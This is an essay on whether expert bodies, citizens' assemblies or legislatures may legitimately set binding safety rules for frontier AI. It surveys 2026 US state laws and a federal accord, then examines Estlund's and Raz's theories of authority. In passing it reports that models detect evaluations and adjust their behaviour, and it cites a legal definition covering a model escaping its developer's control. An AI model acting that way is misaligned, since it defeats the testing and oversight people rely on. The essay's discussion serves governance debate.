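# Experts or citizens: who can legitimately set binding safety rules for frontier AI

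## What a binding AI safety rule decides and who sets such rules today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A single model can write software, draft a contract or search a computer network for weaknesses. Some of these abilities can do serious damage, and legislators in several places have begun to impose safety duties on the companies. People disagree about who should set these duties. Some want a body of technical experts with the power to make rules that developers must obey. Others reply that knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, and that citizens chosen by lottery should make the decisions, or at least share in them. Still others would keep the decision with elected legislatures and the agencies they supervise, or would put experts and citizens on one panel.

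Three American states use computing power to define which AI models their safety laws cover, because "most capable" is too vague for a statute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers any broadly usable model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two figures, according to a law-firm briefing, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the California legislature seems to have recognized this, since it requires the state's Department of Technology to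 advise by January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions.

### Rules, standards, advice and company policy

A binding safety rule is a requirement that a developer must obey or face a legal penalty. It differs from a technical standard, advice, and a company's own policy. A technical standard sets a common way of doing or measuring something, such as how to set up a hacking test so that two laboratories get comparable results from the same model. Companies may ignore a standard unless a statute or contract makes it compulsory. Advice is a recommendation that the recipient may reject. A company's own policy binds the company only as long as its management keeps it.

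A company's policy can become a binding rule, as it does under SB 53. The law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which documents their procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even though no public body chose the framework's most important numbers.

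### One rule taken apart

A hypothetical rule requires a developer to halt deployment of a model if it completes a prescribed simulated network attack in more than N of 10 attempts. Whoever writes this rule makes five separate decisions, even though it reads like an engineering specification.

The rule covers attacks on networks because somebody chose that harm over others, such as biological weapons, fraud or unemployment. The California legislature made the same kind of choice in SB 53 when it defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault,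 extortion or theft if a human did it, carried out without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would fall outside the definition because no single theft causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Somebody must then choose the test and its settings, such as whether a simulated network is well defended or nearly open, whether the model gets an hour or a week, and whether its safety filters are on or off. Each setting changes the score even when the model stays the same. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) also notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so a low score may be weak evidence of low ability.

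The number N is the threshold above which the developer has to stop. If N is 0, one success in ten attempts halts deployment; if N is 9, only ten successes do. Statistics can show how much ten attempts reveal about a model's true success rate. But the choice of N also depends on risk tolerance, or how much chance of harm a society will accept for a given benefit, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about that.

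Suppose the developer has completed only four attempts, or disputes the result. The rule can require the developer to show that the model stays at or below N before release, or it can let the release go ahead until a regulator shows that the model exceeds N. When there is little evidence, who bears this burden of proof may matter more than the value of N. SB 53 assigns the burden to different parties in different disputes. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, and must sue and prove the case as other plaintiffs do. But if an employee who reported a danger shows that the report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

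Finally, a binding rule has to decide what happens after a breach. A requirement to halt deployment does not settle how long the halt lasts, who may lift it, or what the penalty is for ignoring it. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face them, and a firm racing a competitor might treat the penalty as a cost of doing business.

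The same people don't have to make all five decisions. A legislature could specify the harm and the penalty, leave the test to engineers, and let someone else set N.

### Four kinds of body

Most proposals hand some or all of these decisions to one of four kinds of body.

| Body | Who sits | How they get there | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert body | People competent in the subject, meaning that they have the technical knowledge to judge it | Appointment for that knowledge | Binding rules, in the proposals at issue here; often only advice in practice |
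| Citizens' assembly | Ordinary members of the public | Lottery, usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population | Conclusions reached after hearing evidence and deliberating; these bind only if a law gives them that force |
| Mixed panel | Experts and lay citizens together | Appointment for the experts, lottery for the citizens | Whatever its founding law assigns, with both groups holding decision-making power |
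| Elected legislature | Politicians | Election | Any law the constitution allows, including a law that lets another body make rules |

Selection by lottery is also called sortition. Delegation is the transfer of limited rule-making power from an elected legislature to another body. The four kinds can be combined because a legislature could delegate the choice of N to an expert body or a citizens' assembly.

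A stakeholder panel can look like a mixed panel from a distance, and it is something else. SB 53 provides for a consortium of 14 members to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Four come from universities and national laboratories, four are technology experts, three represent labour organisations, and three represent groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. State officials and legislative leaders appoint all of them. The labour and consumer members speak for organised interests, and a citizen who belongs to no organisation has little prospect of a seat. (The consortium has no say over model safety in any case, and it dissolves once it has delivered its report.)

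### Authority, legitimacy and perceived legitimacy

Discussing who can legitimately set N requires distinguishing authority from legitimacy, as the philosopher Estlund does in *Democratic Authority* (2007). Authority is the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. A state's commands are legitimate if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. In Estlund's tax example, if the state's demand does nothing to create a moral obligation to pay, the state lacks authority in that case. If it jails you for not paying and doing so is wrong, it acts illegitimately. A state can have great power to compel people without having either authority or legitimacy.

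Suppose that, under the invented rule, a body sets N at 3 and the model succeeds four times. If the body has authority, the developer has a moral duty to halt, even if its own engineers think 3 was a foolish number. If the command is legitimate, the state does no wrong in penalising a developer that carries on. Estlund uses the jury trial to explain how a mistaken rule can still bind. After a properly conducted trial, the jailer must not free a prisoner because he privately thinks the verdict wrong, and this holds (within limits) even when he is right. Estlund thinks this is partly because trials have some tendency to reach correct verdicts, so a coin flip would not have the same moral force.

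Estlund also denies that expertise alone gives someone authority. A doctor is allowed to operate mainly because the patient consented, not because the doctor knows more, but most people have never consented to the government that rules them.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a body has the right to decide. Surveys can measure this belief, but not authority or legitimacy in Estlund's senses. The belief can also be wrong. A public might trust a panel of celebrated scientists that has no moral claim to command anybody, or distrust a legislature that has one. It still matters in practice, because people who deny a body's right to decide have less reason to cooperate with it. Rost uses "legitimacy" differently, for arrangements whose decisions are justified publicly in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept.

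### Who sets the rules in late 2026

Companies still set most of the numerical thresholds for the most capable models. Rost compares six existing arrangements, relying only on his own judgment, and calls the laboratories' voluntary commitments the operative governance mechanism for such systems. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature accepted that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but said that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Under a purely voluntary framework, the company chooses which harms to address, which tests to use and where to set the thresholds, and it may revise all of these choices. Experts take part as employees or hired outsiders, and lay citizens have no formal role.

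The federal government has so far added a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI), which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the entire process. The one-page accord has no legal force, although its text allows for later incorporation into law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no government-appointed auditor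 and no single testing method; the companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it may bind the six companies in the way that a promise binds the person who makes it. But it creates no authority in Estlund's sense, because the companies promised to do certain things without agreeing to obey anyone's commands. It also does not cover Microsoft, whose chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Under the accord, outside experts evaluate each company's controls, while lay citizens have no role.

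On October 4, after the accord, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a task force that is to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This outreach is consultation and gives those groups no vote. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the named members are mostly officials, with the former AI adviser David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as external participants, and that they have 120 days to report to the president. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the task force formed three committees and a working group on implementing the accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton has said that the task force is considering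 mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Such a requirement would be a binding rule, but recommending it to the president would not put it into force.

Binding rules in the United States come from the states, where elected legislators have used experts as advisers. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened an expert working group. SB 53 seeks to implement the group's June 2025 report, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature fixed the harm and the maximum penalty but left the test and the threshold to the developer, and the Act sets no minimum standard for either. A company could even raise its own threshold, provided it published the revised framework with a justification within 30 days. Lay citizens have one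 small formal role, which is that any member of the public may report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

In September 2026 California added two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But the laws regulate who may conduct an audit and do not require any developer to get one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. An executive order of September 18 went further, giving a state agency until November 16 to develop recommendations, with national experts again in an advisory role, on stationing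 auditors inside frontier laboratories and on a government-verified "kill switch".

Illinois does require an audit under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Act was signed in early July 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, and from 2028 it requires large developers to retain an independent third-party auditor every year, which California and New York do not. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Wilson Sonsini describes the audit as a check of compliance with the Act's framework requirements. An auditor with that task can report that a developer ignored its own N but cannot replace it with a better one.

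New York's law, the RAISE Act, resembles the other two in scope. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protections in the other two laws (DLA Piper, 2026). New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts, so a citizen who thinks a developer has broken its framework can complain but cannot sue to enforce it.

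Congress may still override some state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor has not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on December 2 that states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law.

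In Britain, many regulators share the task, but no single body coordinates them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for an AI bill and a new regulator to close this gap. The European Union has given public officials far more power. Under its AI Act of 2024, which the elected European Parliament and the member governments adopted together, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission's AI Office to a model that poses a risk across the Union. The Act also creates an advisory forum of stakeholders from industry, academia and civil society, but reserves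 no seats on any body for citizens drawn by lot.

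## The test of acceptability to all qualified viewpoints

The independent experts on the European Union's scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, but they cannot order anyone to withdraw it. People who want experts in charge will object that if the panel's members know better than a legislator or a citizen picked by lottery how many successful attacks should halt a model, it seems wrong to let anyone else choose the number.

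Many democrats reject epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, on the grounds that political questions have no true answers or that everyone knows the answers about equally well. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) points out that Estlund finds neither argument conclusive. His own case against epistocracy is more interesting because he grants that some people do know best.

### From knowing better to ruling

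Estlund's argument has six steps.

1. Some political decisions are better than others. Estlund means something modest by this. Anyone who thinks that gender discrimination is unjust already accepts one truth about politics.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions are the better ones.
3. It does not follow that these people may rule. Estlund calls the leap from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy", and his retort to the expert is: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"
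4. The state may exercise power over people only if it can justify that power in terms acceptable to all qualified viewpoints. This is the acceptability test. A qualified viewpoint is one whose objections can defeat a justification.
5. Whichever group someone puts forward as the wisest, a person with a qualified viewpoint can dispute the claim. Estlund calls such a ranking of citizens an invidious comparison.
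6. So a group's superior wisdom cannot justify its rule, even when the wisdom is real.

Religion shows why he resists the leap in step 3. Suppose one religion is true and it isn't yours. If knowledge gave a right to rule, its believers would have a right to rule you, even though you doubt in good conscience that they know anything special. Most people reject that conclusion, and they don't need to settle which religion is true to do so.

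Step 5 needs more defence, because some claims to superior judgment look hard to deny. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund tests it against a mild proposal by the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wanted to give everyone a vote and the educated extra votes. Estlund grants that a well-educated population will, other things equal, rule itself more wisely. He denies that everyone must therefore accept extra votes for the educated, because they may also differ from the rest of the population in other ways. If the people who sought education were more racist than the rest, and remained so after receiving it, their racism might cancel the benefit.

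A defender of Mill could repair the group by drawing from the educated a sample that matches the population in race, class and gender, and in religion too if someone objected on that ground. But an objector might still suspect a bias that nobody can measure, or only that education goes along with some damaging trait nobody has yet thought of. Estlund thinks that even this last suspicion can be a qualified objection. His example is the literacy tests that Southern American states once used to keep black citizens from voting. He thinks such a test would still seem objectionable if someone corrected its results for race, class and gender, and he can find no better explanation than the worry about unknown biases.

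The same worry applies to a panel of AI experts. Even if its founders balanced it by sex, region and employer, its members would all be people who chose to spend their careers on AI. A citizen can accept that they interpret test results better than she does and still suspect that they are unusually keen to see the technology built, or unusually frightened of it. She doesn't have to prove this. If a qualified viewpoint could include her suspicion, the founders cannot justify the panel's power by claiming that its members judge best.

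Holding public hearings first would not help the experts much either. Mill's defenders can accept that a varied discussion improves decisions, since the wise could listen to everyone and then vote among themselves. The hearings might make the experts wiser, but people excluded from the vote could still ask why only the experts got one.

### Whose objections count

Estlund requires a justification to be acceptable only to qualified viewpoints, because otherwise a Nazi could block an arrangement that everyone else accepted. He disqualifies viewpoints that are crazy or vicious. His list of these is open-ended, and includes the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others and the simple wish to subordinate people. An objection that an arrangement fails to make the objector king, or gives too much power to the fairies, may also have no weight.

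The test applies to the grounds of an objection, and nobody has a personal veto. An AI researcher might argue that a simulated network is too easy to attack, and also that the state should obey him because he is exceptionally intelligent. His claim to authority doesn't discredit his technical objection or gain any support from it.

A viewpoint can be qualified even if it is mistaken. Estlund imagines that the pope really does know God's will, and that atheists are therefore wrong. He thinks the state still may not coerce them on the basis of Catholic doctrine. He argues that caring about truth does not require us to count only correct objections, because there is also a truth about what justifies power, and it may be that some mistaken objections can defeat a justification.

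Estlund adapted the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what "reasonable" citizens could accept. In *Reply to Commentators* (2009), he explains that he chose "qualified" because it is blander and lacks the everyday associations of "reasonable". The choice is unfortunate in a debate about technology, where "qualified" suggests technical credentials such as a computer science degree.

### Could experts be the only qualified judges of AI safety?

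The claim that only experts are qualified to judge AI safety rules seems to offer a way to satisfy Estlund's test, but it can mean two things.

If "qualified" means having the technical knowledge to judge the rules properly, the test requires only that experts accept them. An expert body would pass whenever the experts agreed, even if nobody had asked whether they may impose their agreement on the rest of the population. The test would therefore be trivial as a check on expert power. It would also be inconvenient for the experts, because any one of them could veto a rule by rejecting it.

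In Estlund's sense of "qualified", the claim is very hard to defend. Not knowing how a neural network works doesn't make a person's viewpoint crazy or vicious. A nurse might accept every measurement the engineers report and still think that a threshold of three successful attacks in ten exposes her hospital to too much danger. A shopkeeper might doubt that people who own shares in AI companies should choose the threshold. People can raise either objection without technical knowledge, and the engineers cannot dismiss it by showing that they know more about networks.

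It is harder to judge the objection of a man who watches a program break into a network and, minutes later, insists that no program could ever do so. Estlund lets mistaken viewpoints count but excludes crazy ones, and he gives no rule for deciding which this is. It seems right to discount the objection because the man ignores what he has just seen, but an engineer's objection should then be discounted for the same reason.

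Experts can be the whole qualified group only if they all agree that every expert, and nobody else, can defeat a justification. Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, calls a group that meets this condition "insular". Under the acceptability test, nobody may use a claim to justify power unless it is acceptable to every member of the qualified group, and nobody else's acceptance matters. The test is itself a claim used in justifying power, so every member must accept it too.

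He takes the set of all redheads as an example of C. The test fails for this group because many redheads would think it absurd to count only redheads' objections. AI experts are in much the same position. They are also parents, patients and voters, and surely some of them believe that their neighbours are entitled to object to rules about dangerous technology. If even one expert believes this, the group is not insular, and the experts-only test fails by its own standard.

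The defender could expel the dissenters and let C consist only of experts who think that nobody else counts. That group would be insular, but Estlund points out that a religious sect could be too. His example is the Branch Davidians, many of whom died in a battle with federal authorities at Waco, Texas, in 1993. If each Branch Davidian recognised the objections of all the others and of nobody else, the sect would satisfy the requirement as well as the experts do. Each group would endorse itself and reject the other, so agreement within a group cannot show that that group is the right one.

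Estlund concludes that anyone who proposes a version of the test must claim that it is true as well as acceptable to the people it names. A defender of the experts-only version would thus need to argue on moral grounds, rather than from experts' skill at evaluating models, that people without technical knowledge can have no weighty objection to the power experts hold over them.

Lister's *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority* (2010) sets out a similar difficulty for Estlund's own version of the test. If viewpoints lie along a line, and each recognises as qualified the views within a certain distance of itself, people near the left end of the qualified range will recognise some views further left that the test excludes. They may also not recognise views at the right end. For everyone to agree on the same range, someone at one end would have to accept a view at the other end and reject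 a closer one just outside the range.

According to Lister, Estlund answers in the third chapter of *Democratic Authority* that being qualified includes accepting the correct account of who is qualified. Lister replies that this makes the agreement true by definition, so the test meets its own requirement only trivially. Lister's reply seems right, and it matters for AI because a defender of expert rule could copy Estlund and say that nobody who takes lay objections seriously is a real expert. The two sides have to argue instead about whether a person needs technical knowledge for her objection to carry moral weight, and on that question Estlund has much the better case.

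### Why a coin flip is not enough

A procedure can avoid every invidious comparison and still be a bad way to set a safety rule. A regulator who flipped a coin to decide whether a model may go on sale would favour no class, race or profession. Estlund uses coin flips to argue that fairness alone cannot explain why democratic decisions bind people. He suggests that people want a say partly because they expect human judgment to do better than chance.

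David Estlund calls his theory epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). On this theory, a law binds people because of the procedure that produced it, and the procedure has this authority partly because it tends to reach good decisions. A law can still bind when the procedure gets a particular decision wrong. To find the right procedure, one first rules out any whose merits someone with a qualified viewpoint could deny, then chooses the most accurate of the rest, provided that everyone with a qualified viewpoint can see that it does better than chance.

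Suppose, for illustration, that an expert panel would answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no safety questions correctly, a legislature 70 and a coin flip 50. If someone with a qualified viewpoint could deny that the panel is more accurate, Estlund would choose the legislature, even though it would make 20 more mistakes. He acknowledges that some procedures may be more accurate than democracy. Extra mistakes are easier to accept in setting tax rates than in regulating a model that could help someone make a weapon, and much of the case for expert bodies rests on that difference.

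Estlund uses the jury trial as his model of a procedure that meets both conditions. Evidence, cross-examination and joint deliberation make it more accurate than chance, and it doesn't single out any class of citizens as wiser than the rest. He thinks a proper democratic procedure can be neutral in the same way.

Jay (2009), in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy*, reports that Estlund judges decision procedures by how well they avoid "primary bads", namely war, famine, economic or political collapse, epidemic and genocide. That list already includes some of the harms people fear from frontier AI, such as an epidemic engineered with a model's help.

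Estlund rejects the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785, as a basis for the modest accuracy in his theory. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which each voter is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. If the voters judge independently, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as their number grows. Estlund's example has 1,000 people who are each right 51 per cent of the time, and he calls their majority almost certain to be right. The chance is only about 73 per cent, and it takes some 10,000 such voters to reach 98 per cent. This error does not undermine his theory, which does not rely on the theorem. He rejects it because political choices often have more than two options, and people who share a prejudice can do worse than chance.

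This last point applies to lay bodies as much as to electorates. If everyone in a room believed the same false story about what AI models can do, more votes would only make the error more certain. Estlund hopes that discussion will let people correct each other. Choosing people for such a discussion by lottery is different from choosing the outcome by lottery. Whether a body chosen this way would do well enough to pass the test is a question for the case for citizens' assemblies.

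### Duties without consent

Most people never agreed to obey the procedure, so even if it is acceptable and fairly accurate, its authority over them still needs explaining. Estlund explains it with "normative consent". He imagines that he has helped you a great deal lately and now needs your help to clean his garage, under his direction. He argues that if it would be wrong to refuse, then even if you do refuse, you have the same duty to follow his directions as if you had agreed. He then argues that people would be wrong to refuse the authority of a decent jury system, because a society badly needs public justice and needs people committed to obeying it. He thinks the same holds for a democracy that meets his conditions.

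Gopal Sreenivasan objected that Estlund doesn't need to appeal to imaginary consent, because the facts that would make it wrong to refuse consent may create the duty directly. In his *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund asks for a worked-out alternative and adds that democracy has authority even if Sreenivasan is right. The dispute matters little for deciding who should regulate AI.

Estlund holds that normative consent can create a duty to obey but does not give anyone permission to use force. Even if you are wrong to refuse me your car in an emergency, I may not be entitled to take it. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, notes that Estlund applies the acceptability test mainly to coercion and a weaker test to authority. A binding safety rule involves both authority and coercion, so a developer might have a duty to halt a model even if the state lacked a generally acceptable justification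 for fining the developer.

The distinction helps answer an objection that Jay raises. After a traffic accident, the one bystander who knows first aid is in charge, and her knowledge seems enough to put her there. If so, the expert/boss fallacy is not always a fallacy. Estlund can agree that it would be wrong of the others to refuse her instructions. But she has no right to lock up a bystander who ignores her, and her command ends when the ambulance arrives. An AI expert who tells a company how to stop a model that is attacking a hospital is in a similar position, but a permanent panel with power to punish needs further justification.

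### Where the line falls

Another philosopher, David Enoch, rejected the test altogether. By Estlund's account, Enoch objected that Estlund had offered little positive argument for it and had drawn the line between qualified and disqualified viewpoints ad hoc, case by case. Enoch would instead judge political procedures by their consequences. On that view, if expert rule over AI would prevent more harm than any alternative, all things considered, the fact that some people could dispute the experts' wisdom would not rule it out.

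Estlund concedes part of this. His positive argument is brief and extends the idea of religious toleration. It seems wrong, he argues, for some people to command and coerce others whose conscientious views give them no reason to accept the justification. He also admits that he has no general account of which viewpoints count as qualified, but he denies that he needs one. Enoch presumably thinks that some outcomes are good and others bad, and can defend particular examples without a complete theory of the good. Estlund claims the same freedom to argue about viewpoints one at a time.

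That reply is fair for clear cases, since we don't need a theory to see that Nazi views are unqualified and those of sincere atheists are qualified. But disputes over AI will mostly concern people in between, such as a citizen who distrusts all benchmarks because companies have gamed some of them. Estlund offers no method for such cases beyond further argument, and whoever runs the argument has considerable power over its result.

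Jay also suspects that Estlund's sense of where the line falls comes from the democratic convictions his theory is supposed to defend. If we exclude expert rule because people may reasonably reject it, and call the rejection reasonable because we already dislike expert rule, the argument is circular. Jay doesn't conclude that existing democracies should change their basic structure. He thinks the failure matters for proposals to make particular institutions more democratic, and a plan to give citizens a share in AI regulation is one such proposal.

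The religious example partly protects Estlund from the charge of circularity, because people who don't especially favor elections also think that a true religion would not entitle its believers to rule everyone else. But one still has to decide whether knowledge of AI is more like knowledge of God or more like knowledge of first aid. The answer is probably different for measuring what a model can do than for deciding how much danger to accept.

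### Whether expert rule is more rule

Estlund accepts that some people rule others in a democracy too, because the majority on any decision rules the minority. Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote his claim that invidious comparisons add something further to this relation. Quong (2010), in *The distribution of authority*, denies this, arguing that epistocracy involves no more authority than democracy does, at least not in a way that would make it harder to justify. A citizen must obey a rule she opposed whether she was outvoted or overruled by experts. On Quong's reading, Estlund tacitly assumes that equal distributions of power need less justification than unequal ones.

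Estlund had already answered a related objection from Yuval Eylon, who thought that a stable majority could be as troubling as a privileged minority. Estlund replied that in a majority vote everyone has the same number of votes, and the winners are those who turned out to agree. Giving extra votes to named people has to be justified by something about those people, and everyone else can ask "why them and not me?" He added that rotating extra power among factions might avoid the problem, since over time nobody would rank above anybody else.

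The answer explains why unequal power needs a special reason, but it treats equal power as the starting point, as Quong says. Quong keeps this presumption of equality and defends it along Rawls's lines. If his diagnosis is right, citizens could object to an expert panel because it gives them an unequal share of power, even if they all agreed that the experts were wiser. On Estlund's account, such agreement would remove the invidious comparison.

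Eylon also asked why hidden biases should count against the educated and not against majorities. Estlund's reply is weaker here. He says his argument for counting unknown biases "runs out" at the literacy test, and he defends majorities partly by supposing that voters would care more about the common good than they now do. A critic of lay panels could fairly ask to make the same assumption about experts. Estlund responds that public-spirited experts might still have undetected blind spots. Public-spirited citizens might too, but a body open to everyone on equal terms does not base its claim to authority on its members having fewer blind spots than the people they rule.

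### Unequal power that may survive the test

Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Estlund's reasoning does not rule out every form of epistocracy, because he does not consider all the plausible versions. Estlund himself concedes in *Why Not Epistocracy?* that he may not wish to reject the extra power of elected legislators, judges and appointed officials, and the members of an expert AI regulator would be appointed officials. He also says that less would follow about authority if the experts' knowledge were only technical, which could leave room for a panel that only measures a model's abilities.

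Even a narrow claim to expertise can be open to qualified objections. Estlund imagines a scheme that lets rural citizens vote in fewer elections than urban citizens, and a critic who complains that decisions will then lack the rural voters' special insight. He replies that those voters might also have limitations that outweigh the insight, and that someone with a qualified viewpoint could object on that ground. The same objection could be raised against a panel of network security specialists. It is weaker when outsiders can repeat the specialists' tests and check their results, but not when the specialists also choose how much risk the public should bear.

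Officials may also hold power on grounds other than superior wisdom. A judge, for example, can point to the procedure that appointed her and the law that limits her. Landa and Pevnick make the stronger claim that a well-functioning representative democracy can produce rule by the more capable without being open to Estlund's objections. Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, tries to avoid the test by arguing from voters' incompetence instead of experts' authority.

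Lippert-Rasmussen does not conclude that experts should rule. His own reason why greater knowledge need not bring greater authority is that the available options may depend on who is choosing. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose companies resist an expert panel so stubbornly that the best rule it can get them to follow is worth 5 out of 10, while a body with more public support might have options worth up to 8. Even if that body judged less well and picked a rule worth 6, it would do better than the experts. The argument depends on whether public support really widens the options in this way, which is a factual question.

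### How much regulation the test permits

Lister raises a problem for every kind of body that might set the rules. Estlund applies the test to every claim that a justification needs, including factual statements and practical proposals. If no justification passes, the default is that nobody has the power. A rule that halts a model after four successful attacks depends on the factual claim that success in a simulation predicts success outside it, and on a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. Someone with a qualified viewpoint could dispute either. If every such dispute blocks the rule, no body can bind the developer, although the principle was meant to restrain experts.

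Cases such as nuclear weapons suggest a possible solution. Reasonable people disagree about the right policy, but they all prefer some common policy to private armies with bombs, so a democracy may choose among the candidates. The same argument could apply to frontier AI if everyone with a qualified viewpoint preferred some binding safety rule to none. Lister warns that the result depends on how the choice is framed. There may be general agreement that some rule is better than none, but someone will always dissent over whether to set the threshold at three or five.

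The jury analogy suggests that Estlund's view can accommodate the dissenter. The system of trials has to be acceptable to all qualified viewpoints, even if a particular conviction is not. A safety threshold could likewise be binding because an acceptable procedure produced it. It remains open whether each regulatory body must pass the test separately or only the political system as a whole. This is the main point in dispute over delegation to expert agencies.

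Estlund calls his theory a philosophical framework and gives few institutional specifics, mostly as illustrations. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, explains that disputes about practicalities can distract from the moral problems, and that a theory that demands untried things cannot draw on experience of how they work. He proposes no regulator for dangerous technologies and leaves it to others to work out what his principles recommend in practice.

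## The case for giving expert bodies binding authority

The best argument for giving expert bodies binding authority is based on what the people who have to obey them gain by obeying. With it, defenders can answer Estlund's question to the expert, "what makes you boss?", without claiming that experts deserve the job.

### Obedience as a service

*Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (Peter, 2019) explains the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. Under this conception, an authority must base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. Someone has authority over you if you would comply better with those reasons by following her orders than by acting on your own judgment. Her order replaces your own weighing of the reasons. You may not treat it as one more consideration to weigh, because you would then be relying again on the judgment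 that her order was meant to improve on.

Suppose an expert panel sets N at 3 in the invented rule from earlier, which halts deployment after more than N successful attacks in ten. Even without the panel, the developer has a strong reason not to release a model that will help criminals break into hospitals. On Raz's view, the panel has authority if the developer would act on that reason more reliably by obeying the panel than by deciding for itself.

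A panel with no stake in the release might decide better than the developer, even though the developer's engineers know the model better than any outsider does. The company loses money every week that the model stays off the market, and people who have spent a year building it will be tempted to explain away a fourth successful attack. The panel could also compare results from several companies.

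Suppose, as a made-up example, that an AI company would get 70 out of 100 safety decisions right and an expert panel would get 90 right. If the company always obeys the panel, its mistakes fall from 30 to 10. It therefore has a reason to obey even when its engineers feel sure the panel is wrong, unless they can tell in advance which disagreements they are right about.

### Advice and orders

The philosopher Stephen Darwall thought that people who make this argument confuse advice with authority. A financial expert may know exactly how you should save for retirement, and you might do best by always doing what she says, but she has no authority over you. Darwall concluded that authority rests on people's standing to hold one another to account, not on expertise. Citizens can exercise that standing through an elected government. By Peter's account, Raz conceded that expertise is not enough by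 itself, but held that it matters when it is combined with something else, such as a need for coordination or for somebody to fix a boundary that would otherwise stay vague.

AI safety thresholds involve both a partly arbitrary choice and a need for coordination. A rule must specify a value for N, even though no fact about networks makes 3 right and 4 wrong. Companies also have a reason to use the same value, because one that accepts an N of 3 while its rivals use 7 may lose customers without making the public much safer.

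Peter borrows an idea from David Enoch to explain how an order can create a duty in such cases. Drivers always have a reason to stop for anyone who starts to cross the road, and a pedestrian "triggers" that reason by stepping off the kerb. A government that tells everyone to drive on the left also triggers a reason, because drivers already had reason to coordinate, whereas the retirement adviser only points one out. If an AI panel announced an N of 3, and companies could count on their rivals to comply, each would have a new reason to adopt 3.

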